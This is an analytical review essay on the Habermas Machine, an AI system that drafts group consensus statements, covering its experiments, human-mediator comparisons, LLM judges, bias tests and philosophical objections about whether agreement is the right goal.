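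Comparing favourites is fairer, since each member can pick the most like-minded of the three opinions. Members still preferred their favourite system statement about two times in three, which suggests that the statements did more than echo a member's own side of the argument. However, each member could pick a different favourite, so the result doesn't show that any one statement would have beaten any one opinion across the whole group. It also doesn't show how well a member would have done if asked to write a statement for the whole group.

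### Secretly leaving people out

All these results could arise if the model had simply learned to write sensible, moderate paragraphs that most British participants would accept, whatever their group had said. To test this, the researchers gave the system only three or four of the group's five opinions for some statements in the main evaluation, and nobody in the group knew whose were missing. If the statements were generic, the people left out should have liked them as much as the others did.

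Excluded members agreed less with these statements than included members did. The researchers compared the median agreement of included and excluded members for each statement and found an average gap of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero (−0.05 to 0.25), and was significantly smaller than the gap in agreement (p = 0.0036).

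Both sets of people in this test rated the same statement, so its general quality cannot explain a difference between their ratings. The excluded members also had no reason to feel slighted. The test shows fairly convincingly that the system's statements depend on what the group's members wrote, and that people were not just using the agreement scale to reward good writing.

The gap probably understates how much the content depends on the group. If four members favour subsidies for house prices and the system leaves one of them out, the statement will hardly change, and the excluded supporter will be as happy with it as the others. The average mixes such cases with those where the system left out the only person who held a view. Splitting the results by whether anyone else in the group shared the missing member's view would show how much a single opinion can matter.

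But a gap between included and excluded members doesn't show that the statement treated the included ones fairly. The statement about house prices repeated one supporter's opinion almost word for word. A system that always copied one of the opinions it received would also please the included members more than the excluded ones, because the person it copied would be among them. So the test rules out a generic statement, but it doesn't distinguish a good compromise from a copy of one member's opinion.

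### A contest with paid human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, a kind of comparison the 2022 study did not make. The experiment had 439 people in 75 groups of up to six. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The bonuses could raise a mediator's pay by about half. In each of four rounds, the other members wrote opinions and then judged one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

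Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions gave an estimate of 57.5% (95% interval 53.5% to 61.4%). Participants also agreed more with the machine's statements and rated them higher for quality. The odds of a higher rating were 36% greater for agreement and 54% greater for quality.

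The advantage is modest, and much smaller than the 2022 system's advantage over prompted models, although the two studies measured preference in different ways. Amateurs with some training and a financial incentive were evidently much harder to beat than prompted language models of that period.

Length could explain part of the difference. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had revised their instructions over several pilot tests to encourage mediators to write more. Longer statements got better rankings and higher ratings for agreement and quality. After adjusting for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues claim this adjusted advantage in the main text only for agreement, so it is less certain for rankings and quality.

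They also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. Outsiders have no side in the argument, so they can better judge whether a statement describes the group accurately, though they can't speak for the group.

| Quality | What the outside raters found |
|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine better (p = 0.001) |
| Illogical | Machine less so (p = 0.022) |
| Captures the majority's view | Machine better (p = 0.037) |
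| Reflects the writer's own opinion | Machine less so (p = 0.028) |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No reliable difference |
| Includes the minority's view | No reliable difference |
| Polarising | No reliable difference |

The raters scored nine qualities, and with that many tests, a few results near p = 0.03 are weak evidence. Only the result for clarity and informativeness would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

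The article's abstract and one-page summary are more favourable than these details. The abstract by Tessler and colleagues says that the 5,734 participants rated the machine's statements as "more informative, clear, and unbiased" than the human ones. But 5,734 is the number of people in the whole study, and these ratings came from the 155 outsiders. The one-page summary also claims higher ratings for "perceived fairness". That could refer to the finding that the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But the outsiders saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, which is arguably more important for a mediator.

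The mediators were also less skilled than the word "mediator" suggests. They were ordinary participants, and Tessler and colleagues call them "nonprofessional". They did have instructions and practice for this task, so the forum post *habermas machine* is wrong to call them untrained. This experiment also had no critique round, so neither side could revise its statements. That made the comparison even, but it removed the back-and-forth with the parties, which is probably what professional mediators do best.

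The Habermas Machine also had an advantage, since it could draft 16 candidates and pick the winner of a simulated vote, while the mediator submitted a single text. A mediator who could choose from the machine's drafts, or edit the winning one, might have done better than either alone. The experiment didn't include that combination, although an organisation would probably use the system that way.

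The clearest difference was speed. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues say that speed, rather than better mediation, is the main practical benefit, and the results support this. A 56–44 preference over amateurs wouldn't justify replacing a skilled mediator, but a group without a mediator could find it very useful to get a draft of similar standard almost at once.

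### Language models as judges

Testing with people is expensive. The 2022 study cost about £46,000 in total, and testing any change to the system would require new participants. Many researchers have therefore used a language model to judge the statements instead, including in some of the studies described in earlier sections.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language model judges match people. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions from people in the United States and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question, then rated a summary on a five-point scale for how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers then gave various language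 models the same material, including the person's written opinion, and asked them to fill in the same form.

The language models' scores matched people's only loosely. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, did not exceed 0.4 on any measure. Averaged over the measures, the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. A small model trained on 3,600 of the human judgements reached about 0.48 on the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.20 puts two randomly chosen ratings in the right order about 57% of the time, and one with 0.48 does so about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

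Some of the shortfall comes from the data, not the judges. A single rating is partly noise, and each person rated a summary only once, so the data can't show how consistently people rate. Repeat ratings like those in the 2022 study would have shown this. The raters also hadn't contributed to the summaries they judged, so they were closer to the outsiders in the 2024 experiment than to members of the group. The language models tested are now at least a year old, but the 2026 test of GPT-6 Luna on two researchers' preferences suggests that a stronger model can't make up for knowing very little about the person.

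Comparing whole systems is easier for a judge, because errors about individuals tend to average out. The trained judge ranked the five models' summaries in an order that correlated at 0.70 with people's order, but with only five models, a random order would do at least as well about 12% of the time. The researchers then used the judge to rank 18 models, whose scores ran from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps between neighbouring models are so small that the order probably means little.

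The same judge scored summaries as less representative of some people than others. On a question about tariffs, people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them got representation scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else. That difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models. Random splits of the participants produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the difference. However, these scores come from the trained judge, and nobody asked these people whether they felt left out.

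Language models do much better at judging which side a statement takes. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four people and a language model labelled the stance of 40 statements. The researchers left out one person at a time and compared that person's label and the model's with the average of the other three people's. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons and the person in 10, with ties in the rest. A language model can evidently stand in for a human rater on this task.

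These two results are compatible. Most readers will agree on which side a statement takes, so a model that gives the typical answer does well at identifying it. People differ in how far they agree with a statement, and the typical answer is wrong for the people whose dissent matters most. A language model could therefore reasonably check that a system's candidate statements cover both sides, or flag a statement that contradicts the views of half the group, but it can't yet replace the group's own ratings.

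### Scoring quality apart from support

Agreement ratings can also reward statements with very little content. *Agora* (2026), a study of a tool for teaching people to find consensus with AI personas, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Under its scoring guide, "the wage should be fair" may get high support but a low quality score, while a detailed proposal with a clear stance may get the reverse.

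A language model scores each statement out of 100 on clarity, coherence, use of evidence, how specific and actionable it is, and how well it acknowledges uncertainty. The measure of specificity and actionability is the most useful addition, because a vague statement could easily have scored well on the 2022 quality scale. Testing whether a statement gives the group something to act on would show whether a system had raised agreement by removing content. The results on judges are a reason to have people check a sample of the model's scores.

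### Simulated groups

Researchers can also save money by simulating the participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how well simulation works for groups that had tried to solve the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a matching group of language-model agents and gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion.

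The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. In a comparison based on submitted answers from 98 groups, the gap was 34 percentage points when the models answered directly and 44 when they reasoned first. A second comparison of 45 groups, matched for how many people took part, gave almost the same gaps. Reaching consensus didn't make the simulated groups more likely to be right.

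The gap may be a different size for political questions, since most of them don't have a correct answer as a logic puzzle does. Still, simulated people will probably agree too easily in tests of consensus-writing systems.

Shao also found that the consensus rate among the human groups ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how the scoring treated participation and final answers. About a fifth of the participants never posted. The 40.8% figure from 2022 may depend on a similar choice, since unanimity is easier to reach if the count leaves out members who failed the reliability filter.

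## Whether views moved and whose view counted

People can agree with a consensus statement without changing their minds about the question, so Tessler and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the position statements before and after each session.

### How far groups converged

They turned each group's ratings into an index called group agreement, which is the gap between the shares of members on the two sides:

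$$
\text{group agreement} = 100 \times \frac{|\,\text{number who agree} - \text{number who disagree}\,|}{\text{number of members}}
$$

If four of five members agree that taxes are too high and one disagrees, group agreement is 80% minus 20%, or 60 points. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Neutral members count for neither side, so a group with four in favour and one neutral scores 80.

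The index changes only when a member crosses the midpoint or moves on or off it. A member who goes from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" moves two points on the scale without changing the group's score. If that member then moves to "somewhat agree", a 4–1 group becomes unanimous and its score rises from 60 to 100. The index also doesn't show which side is ahead, so a group that went from 4–1 in favour to 4–1 against would score 60 both times.

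Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first of the three main cohorts, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, an average of about eight. When a lone dissenter joins the other four members, agreement rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight is what we would see if this happened in one discussion out of five and nothing changed in the rest. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort and by similar amounts in the other two. These figures exclude discussions in which a member dropped out, so a group couldn't become unanimous by losing its dissenter.

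At the end of each round, participants also reported whether their view had changed. In 30.1% of answers they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion, in 60.3% that their view had not changed, and in 4.6% that it had changed in some other way. Yet in 66.6% of answers they chose the final group statement over the opinion they had originally written as the best expression of their current view. So in at least about 27% of answers, participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own. In those cases the statement probably expressed what they already thought, or something close to it.

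The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the rest of the group had thought at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift their views. But people already inclined to move towards the group would probably like its statement more, which could also explain the result.

### People who only read each other's opinions

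A group statement contains other people's views, and reading those views might have been enough to persuade participants without any mediation. To test this, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups write opinions and then rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement fell by half a point, which was not a significant change (p = 0.64), and the difference from the main cohorts was significant. So people did not converge just because they answered the same question twice or learned what the others thought.

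The article's one-page summary says these participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which makes the control sound more like a conversation than it was, because they could read and rate views but not reply to them. They also had no criticism phase, so they did less work on each question than the other cohorts.

Live discussion can move people without a mediator. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups of three discussed American policy questions. Some people first reflected with an AI's guidance, while others were in a "static" condition or a control group. Overall, people moved 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the AI, 0.76 in the static condition and 0.79 in the control group. The AI affected when people moved more than how far. Those who used it had shifted 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group,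 which did more of its moving during the discussion. These distances count movement in any direction, so they don't show that anyone converged. But they make it hard to assume that people reconsider because of a mediator's text.

Human mediators may make people's views converge as the machine does. In an exploratory analysis of the contest with paid mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the mediator's statement won. They suggest that consulting people privately and then proposing a text may matter more than who writes it. The forum post *habermas machine* reports, without limiting the claim to those rounds, that human and machine mediators did about equally well at raising group agreement. However, every group read one statement from each source, so the groups that preferred the human's text had also read the machine's. Assigning each group to only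 one mediator would settle the question.

### How much weight the minority got

A system trained to win agreement could do well by writing for the majority and ignoring everyone else. To check for this, the researchers measured where each text fell between the two sides of its question.

They used a sentence encoder, the kind of software that had sorted the 2022 questions by topic, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers. For each question they encoded a plain "yes" ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain "no", and drew a line between the two. They then projected every opinion and group statement onto that line. Writing *e* for a text's list of numbers, and setting the scale so that the plain "no" scores 0 and the plain "yes" scores 1, the position of text *x* is

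$$
s(x) = \frac{(e_x - e_{\text{no}}) \cdot (e_{\text{yes}} - e_{\text{no}})}{\lVert e_{\text{yes}} - e_{\text{no}} \rVert^2}
$$

The researchers then modeled the group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights that add up to 1. The minority's total weight is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose a lone dissenter's opinion scores 0.2 and the other four members' opinions all score 0.8. A statement at 0.68 gives the dissenter a weight of 20%, which is an equal share for one of five people. A statement at 0.62 gives the dissenter 30%. The researchers fitted the weights across many groups at once, separately for each kind of split, and averaged the results.

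Minorities made up 29% of the group on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03), which means each minority member's opinion counted for nearly 40% more than each majority member's. Tessler and colleagues believe that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves in the minority's direction.

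This result may not carry over to larger groups or simpler systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found the gap against people in the minority not only on tariffs but also on a question about how AI changes people's lives, and in every model's summaries. The models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, without a simulated vote or criticisms, and a minority among 1,000 people is much easier to leave out of a summary than one or two people out of five.

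### Whether text weight measures fair treatment

People's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. About 77% of the 1,047 rounds began with some disagreement. Depending on the cohort, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

This gap is larger than it looks, because majorities have more members who could switch sides. If everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would grow more often. If each change was one person switching sides, the figures imply that a minority member was about three times as likely to switch as a majority member. This estimate is rough because neutral members can also join either side, but random variation in people's ratings would tend to make minorities grow.

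The minority got more than its share of the text, yet its members still moved further than the majority did. Seeing their own argument in the joint statement may have made the rest easier to accept, as a good mediator would hope. A less flattering possibility is that they gave up their position on the issue and gained only some wording, and the weights would be the same in either case.

There are several reasons not to treat the weight as a measure of fairness:

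- A text's position on the line is only loosely related to its writer's view. The positions of people's opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.64, which accounts for 41% of the variation.
- A vague statement can score well. In the example above, a text at 0.5 would give the lone dissenter half of the total weight, even if it said only that both sides have good arguments.
- Anything that doesn't lie between "yes" and "no" drops out. The education campaign in the speed-limit statement was its main concession to the person who wanted lower limits, and this measure would probably miss most of it.
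- The benchmark is the number of heads. The title of an e-letter to *Science* by Spang and Coeckelbergh, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, points to the difficulty. If one member of a group lives beside the road in question and four only drive on it, a weight of 20% is proportional but not obviously fair.

Asking the minority members would be more informative. Their agreement ratings, separated from the majority's, would show whether the revision satisfied them. An experiment could also offer them a choice between the group's statement and one that recorded their dissent.

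### What moved in the citizens' assembly

The three main cohorts discussed many different questions, so their results can't show whether separate groups tend to reach the same conclusion. In the virtual citizens' assembly, all the groups drawn from the representative sample of 200 people discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose significantly there too, and on five of the questions people tended to move in the same direction whichever group they were in.

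| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | p < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | p < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | p < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | p < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | p < 0.05 |

Views on Brexit did not change at all, as Tessler and colleagues expected, because people are more entrenched on that issue. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not significant (p = 0.156). The other questions were about the retirement age and the value of the internet.

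On asylum and national pride, a position that fewer than half of participants had supported ended up with more than half. The machine evidently didn't just amplify views that were already popular in the sample, even though majorities within groups tended to grow.

Tessler and colleagues label this analysis exploratory. With nine questions, the results on prisons and asylum would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the other three might not. More seriously, everyone in the assembly used the machine, so we cannot tell how far their ratings would have moved without it. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the claim as worded. If the researchers had given half of the participants the opposite claim ("we should not be trying to reduce the number of people in prison"), they could have checked whether people simply become more favourable to a claim after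 thinking about it for a while.

### The test for model bias

When separate groups all shift their views in the same direction, they may have heard good arguments, or the same language model may have written all their statements in a way that favored that direction.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the model's lean was moving people. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If the lean had an effect, groups with a higher fraction should have shifted further towards "agree". The relationship was positive but not significant (0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). In the main cohorts, they also tested whether statements that leaned towards the majority predicted movement towards the majority, and found no significant relationship (0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37).

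The article reasonably says that the assembly result is evidence against bias driving the shifts. Its one-page summary goes too far in saying that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The 95% interval for the assembly runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. Errors in placing texts on the line would also tend to push the estimate towards zero.

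A more basic problem with the design is that it compares groups with one another. If the model favoured easier asylum by the same amount in every group, the test would find nothing, however strongly the model influenced people. A statement can also match the group's median view exactly while giving the best argument for one side and a weak one for the other.

A comparison group without AI would reveal a lean shared by all the groups that use it. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at Google DeepMind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In the larger study, 675 people in groups of three held three five-minute chats about how to split real donations between three charities. They chatted once without AI, once with a language model that mainly summarised, and once with a model that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Compared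 with the chats without AI, the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising model and 5.5 points lower with the other.

The models probably had this effect by restating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which seems to have turned stray suggestions into reference points. The analysis by charity was exploratory, though both results had p values below 0.001. The finding is relevant to the Habermas Machine because the 2022 system sometimes repeated one member's opinion as the group's. A copied opinion could influence a group in the same way, even if the model had no political lean.

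Another approach is to accept that models influence people and test whether they do so as a good deliberation would. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and compared the changes of opinion with those recorded in four earlier Deliberative Polls. The models shifted opinions substantially, and in similar directions to the polls. The same comparison for the assembly's nine questions would be a much better test of bias than the correlation between groups, provided that the polls' briefing papers were balanced.

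### Perceived objectivity

Participants in the 2024 study knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that this knowledge may have affected the results. According to MINT Research's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. They call for research into how such perceptions shape outcomes.

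The machine's developers decided which statements were good enough to train on and which voting rule would choose the winner. Other reasonable decisions would have produced different statements from the same opinions. If participants moved towards the group statement because they believed it was a neutral calculation of the group's views, some of the convergence would reflect deference rather than common ground. The control group can't rule this out because its members never saw a statement.

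*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on one-to-one conversations which suggests that perceptions of this kind matter. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT try to persuade 2,144 Americans on an economic question where their view differed from that of most economists. The model persuaded people less if they had first read a warning that its training data was skewed towards sources favouring the opposing party. A mediator that isn't trying to persuade could well be less affected, but the result makes Cohen and Kugelberg's worry fairly plausible. The same design would work for group statements, with half of the groups reading an explanation of how the system picks a winner before they rate anything.

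Parisi and colleagues found that participants preferred discussions with a language model, most often because they felt more included, although the model did not make their contributions more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions where the model shifted their allocations.

Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which several of them presented at a workshop a month before the letter came out, discusses some of the same issues. It acknowledges that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they write. It recommends that designers build principles of fairness into the system and monitor whether it follows them. It also describes the voting rule as a "transparent lever" for deciding whose views count. The rule is transparent to the designers,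 but participants can't object to it if they don't know it exists.

An essay on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, criticizes the 2024 study for not measuring how participants felt about one another. A group could end up with a shared statement and no more respect for its opponents than before. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a heated online political conversation. The assistant made both people more willing to let opponents express their views, but didn't change their positions on policy. The Habermas Machine did change participants' positions, but it is unknown whether it also made them more tolerant of people who disagreed.

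### Later studies and lasting change

All the participants in the 2024 study lived in the UK, though Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think their findings depend on the British setting. No other team appears to have repeated the procedure, and the later American experiments tested other uses of AI.

In the most similar experiment, by Parisi and colleagues, language models raised groups' consensus scores slightly but not significantly. The scores had little room to rise, since the median group scored 100 out of 100 after its discussion. The researchers had also given groups an incentive to agree by giving more weight to the donations of those that did. So this is weak evidence against the 2024 result, which came from questions on which people had no such incentive.

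A closer test outside the UK is under way in Finland. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 experiment in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The experiment separately varies whether AI helps participants learn about the topic and whether it helps integrate their viewpoints, so it should show which kind of help changes attitudes, knowledge and trust. The conference abstract gives the design but no results.

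There is even less evidence on how long changes of view last. Participants in the 2024 study gave their final ratings at the end of the session, roughly half an hour after finishing the first question and immediately after the last. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's attitudes stayed changed after a dialogue with an AI, but those people talked to a chatbot rather than reading a statement written for their group. Participants also drop out before follow-ups. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats argued with an AI partner, only 350 of the 527 people who completed the first session completed the second.

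The citizens' assembly could easily have repeated the first week's position statements at the end of the third weekly session, which would have shown whether the shifts on those questions had lasted two weeks.

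## Whether agreement is the right goal

The 2022 and 2024 studies both count more agreement as a better result, which several philosophers and political theorists dispute. Some of their objections rest on predictions that an experiment could test, such as that people who never meet will not learn to respect one another. Others concern what democracy is for, and agreement ratings could not settle those.

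### Deliberation without conversation

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a critic of Democratic AI, imagines people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. He accepts that the 2024 findings are statistically sound and that technology might be able to optimise the search for consensus, but he doesn't think the procedure counts as deliberation. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, so a system that spares them this friction removes the most meaningful part of the work.

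Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar objection in more detail. Participants write and judge alone, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where automation leaves people with small, repetitive tasks. He also objects that the machine treats members' preferences as raw material, when deliberation should help them work out what their preferences ought to be. His account of how the machine adds up preferences fits the 2022 system better than the 2024 one, which replaced the welfare function with ranked votes, but the objection applies to both.

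The description is mostly accurate, but it leaves out that participants explain their opinions and that a statement can include their reasons, as the speed-limit statement did with fuel efficiency and pollution. Participants still can't question the person who gave a reason. Palomo Hernández also claims that any change of view must come from the machine "imposing" a potential agreement. That is too strong, since participants could rate a statement as low as they liked, and in about 60% of answers they said their view hadn't changed.

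Whether people lose trust and empathy this way is an empirical question. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* accepts that they might, and that a policy people support can still fail if they don't trust one another. It suggests that this matters more for settling a conflict than for agreeing on the text of a document. It also reports surveys from the 2024 study, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This partly answers the question, raised in the Communications of the ACM essay, of whether participants come away understanding their opponents better, but the surveys don't show that participants respect their opponents more.

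The same defence cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, in which participants in online deliberative polls rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Those participants were talking to one another by video, so the study supports using AI to chair a conversation but provides little evidence about using it to replace one.

An experiment could let half the groups talk before they receive a statement and then ask all the members what they think of one another. If members of the groups that talked thought no better of one another, the practical worry would mostly disappear. Critics who think a decision gets its legitimacy from citizens justifying it to one another would still reasonably object, because their objection doesn't depend on how members regard one another afterward.

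### Participation, equality and quality

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* mainly replies that every existing method also gives something up. It starts from a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation conflict with one another. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but it doesn't require anyone to think the issue through. A deliberative poll gives a small sample equal time to consider an issue, but is hard to scale up. An online forum can combine open participation with discussion, but organised or well-resourced groups can dominate it.

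The essay argues that AI could ease all three problems:

- **Participation.** People can compete with the machine at mediating groups of five, but no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. The amount of text that the leading models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.
- **Equality.** Designers can choose a voting rule that gives every member the same weight, or one that gives a minority more.
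- **Quality.** AI assistants could help people find reliable information and express their views.

The argument about participation is the strongest, because critics tend to compare the machine with a good face-to-face meeting, which most people affected by a policy will never get to attend. For them, the realistic alternative to writing to a machine may be having no say.

Palomo Hernández answers that a process doesn't reach the wider public just by adding individuals. Parties, unions and associations carry arguments between small forums and everyone else, and the Habermas Machine has no role for them. He thinks using it would lower the standard for deliberation to a minimum.

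Whether AI eases the trilemma depends on what deliberation means. If it means forming a considered opinion, a good assistant could help a million people do it. If it means answering one another's reasons, adding more people who each write to a model would make the process more inclusive but not more deliberative, which is the trade-off Fishkin described.

Statements for larger groups are also harder to check. Five people can notice that nobody proposed an education campaign, but it is hard to tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions includes some that no one expressed. The essay suggests having models criticise the statement, citing an earlier experiment in which model-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. This would help catch mistakes, but people would still have to decide how far to trust the models' criticisms.

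### What Habermas said about consensus

Tessler and colleagues named their machine after Habermas, but some critics think they misread him. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) argues that AI can benefit deliberation but that using it to generate consensus raises problems, including what kind of agreement it produces. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe reads Habermas as saying that the right kind of discussion has consensus as a precondition and should not be organised around reaching it.

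Someone who argues in good faith about speed limits, for example, assumes that good reasons could persuade either side. This assumption is a precondition of real argument, since without it they would only be bargaining or putting on a show. But the argument can still end in disagreement.

Passages that Palomo Hernández quotes from a 2022 article by Habermas support this reading. Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and writes that deliberative politics lets us "improve our beliefs through political disputes". He asks participants to be open to agreement, and treats someone who only wants to impose a position as acting strategically. If people improve their beliefs through disputes, a procedure that keeps them apart removes something he thought essential.

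But agreement is more than a "precondition" in his theory. In his discourse ethics, as Zaghouani summarises it, a norm is valid if everyone affected *could* agree to it as a participant in rational discussion, so agreement is also a test of whether a norm is justified. But the test concerns what people could accept after a full exchange of arguments, and five ratings after a quarter of an hour can't show that. The critics seem to be right that the theory doesn't support maximising the agreement people actually express.

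This part of the dispute is about how to interpret Habermas, and a mediator can be useful without fitting any particular theory. The interpretation would matter if an organisation cited Habermas to claim that a statement was legitimate because people rated it highly.

Palomo Hernández argues that the theory also requires both the outcomes and the procedure to stay open to challenge, and that the machine meets neither requirement. His objection about outcomes seems weak, because a group can take up the same question again, and Tessler and colleagues expect some differences to persist.

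Palomo Hernández's complaint about the procedure is stronger. Participants in the experiments didn't choose the questions, and the wording could carry assumptions. One of the researchers' example questions was whether it would be good to "further increase" corporation taxes, which implies that they have already gone up. He accepts that a group could bring its own questions. But participants also had no say over the voting rule or the training data, and bringing their own questions wouldn't change that.

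He also says that the machine fails if it doesn't produce an agreement. But it returns a statement however divided the members are, because the procedure has no step for reporting that they can't agree. A group can therefore receive a joint statement even when its members don't share a view.

### Settling what people disagree about

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* offers a definition of common ground that would deal with much of this. In linguistics, common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Under this definition, a group could find common ground by agreeing on what it disagrees about. A statement could read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and the group could then vote or negotiate on Y.

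The system could also write clear accounts of disputes. This is a good answer to critics who regard conflict as a normal part of politics, because a clear account helps people continue the argument. But the experiments mostly tested statements of shared belief.

It isn't clear whether a description of the dispute would win the machine's simulated election. It might do well because people can endorse it without conceding anything, or it might lose to a pleasantly worded statement of shared beliefs. Researchers could test this by including both kinds of statement among the candidates. They would also need another measure of success, such as whether both sides think the description is accurate or whether it shortens the next meeting.

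### Whether support rewards vagueness

A system that selects for high endorsement could learn to write statements with so little content that nobody rejects them. The evidence from small groups is fairly reassuring, since outside raters in 2024 found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. But the developers accept in an essay that this may not hold in much larger groups.

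*Agora* comes closest to measuring the problem. An AI first interviewed 90 US residents about the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. In the main study, 44 university students wrote a policy on each topic. GPT-4.1 used the interview transcripts to predict how much each interviewee would support each policy, and students could revise their policies as often as they liked. Those who won the most predicted support got a $50 bonus. Some students could also click on an interviewee to hear 60 to 90 seconds of their recorded reasons, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

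Both groups of students raised average predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. To compare the quality of the statements, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 score them. For a valid statement, the score is

$$
Q = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3} + \frac{J}{2} + P\right)
$$

where *S* is how specific it is (0 to 3), *J* is how well it justifies itself (0 to 2), and *P* is 1 if it acknowledges opposing views and 0 if it doesn't. Students who could hear the recordings averaged 0.46, and the others averaged 0.35 (p = 0.053).

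This shows that statements can have the same predicted support but different quality scores, but it is weak evidence about vagueness. Specificity was almost the same in the two groups, at 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. About four fifths of the gap came from *P*, which averaged 0.59 with the recordings and 0.31 without. *P* is also easy to raise, since adding "although some people disagree" could increase the score by a third of a point, as much as going from no clear stance to a policy with several linked conditions.

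In interviews, one student who hadn't heard the recordings described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself" to win support. Another, who had heard them, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". These students had much the same goal as a system that selects statements by predicted endorsement, and some of them found that vagueness helped. Real people might be harder to please than GPT-4.1 predicted, though. It predicted the interviewees' original votes with 82% accuracy, but its predictions of their reactions to the students' drafts weren't checked.

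A more direct test would use the ratings that Tessler and colleagues have published. Researchers could score how specific each statement is, then check whether group members agreed more with the vaguer of the statements they rated on the same question. Comparing statements within a group matters because some questions are easier to agree on than others.

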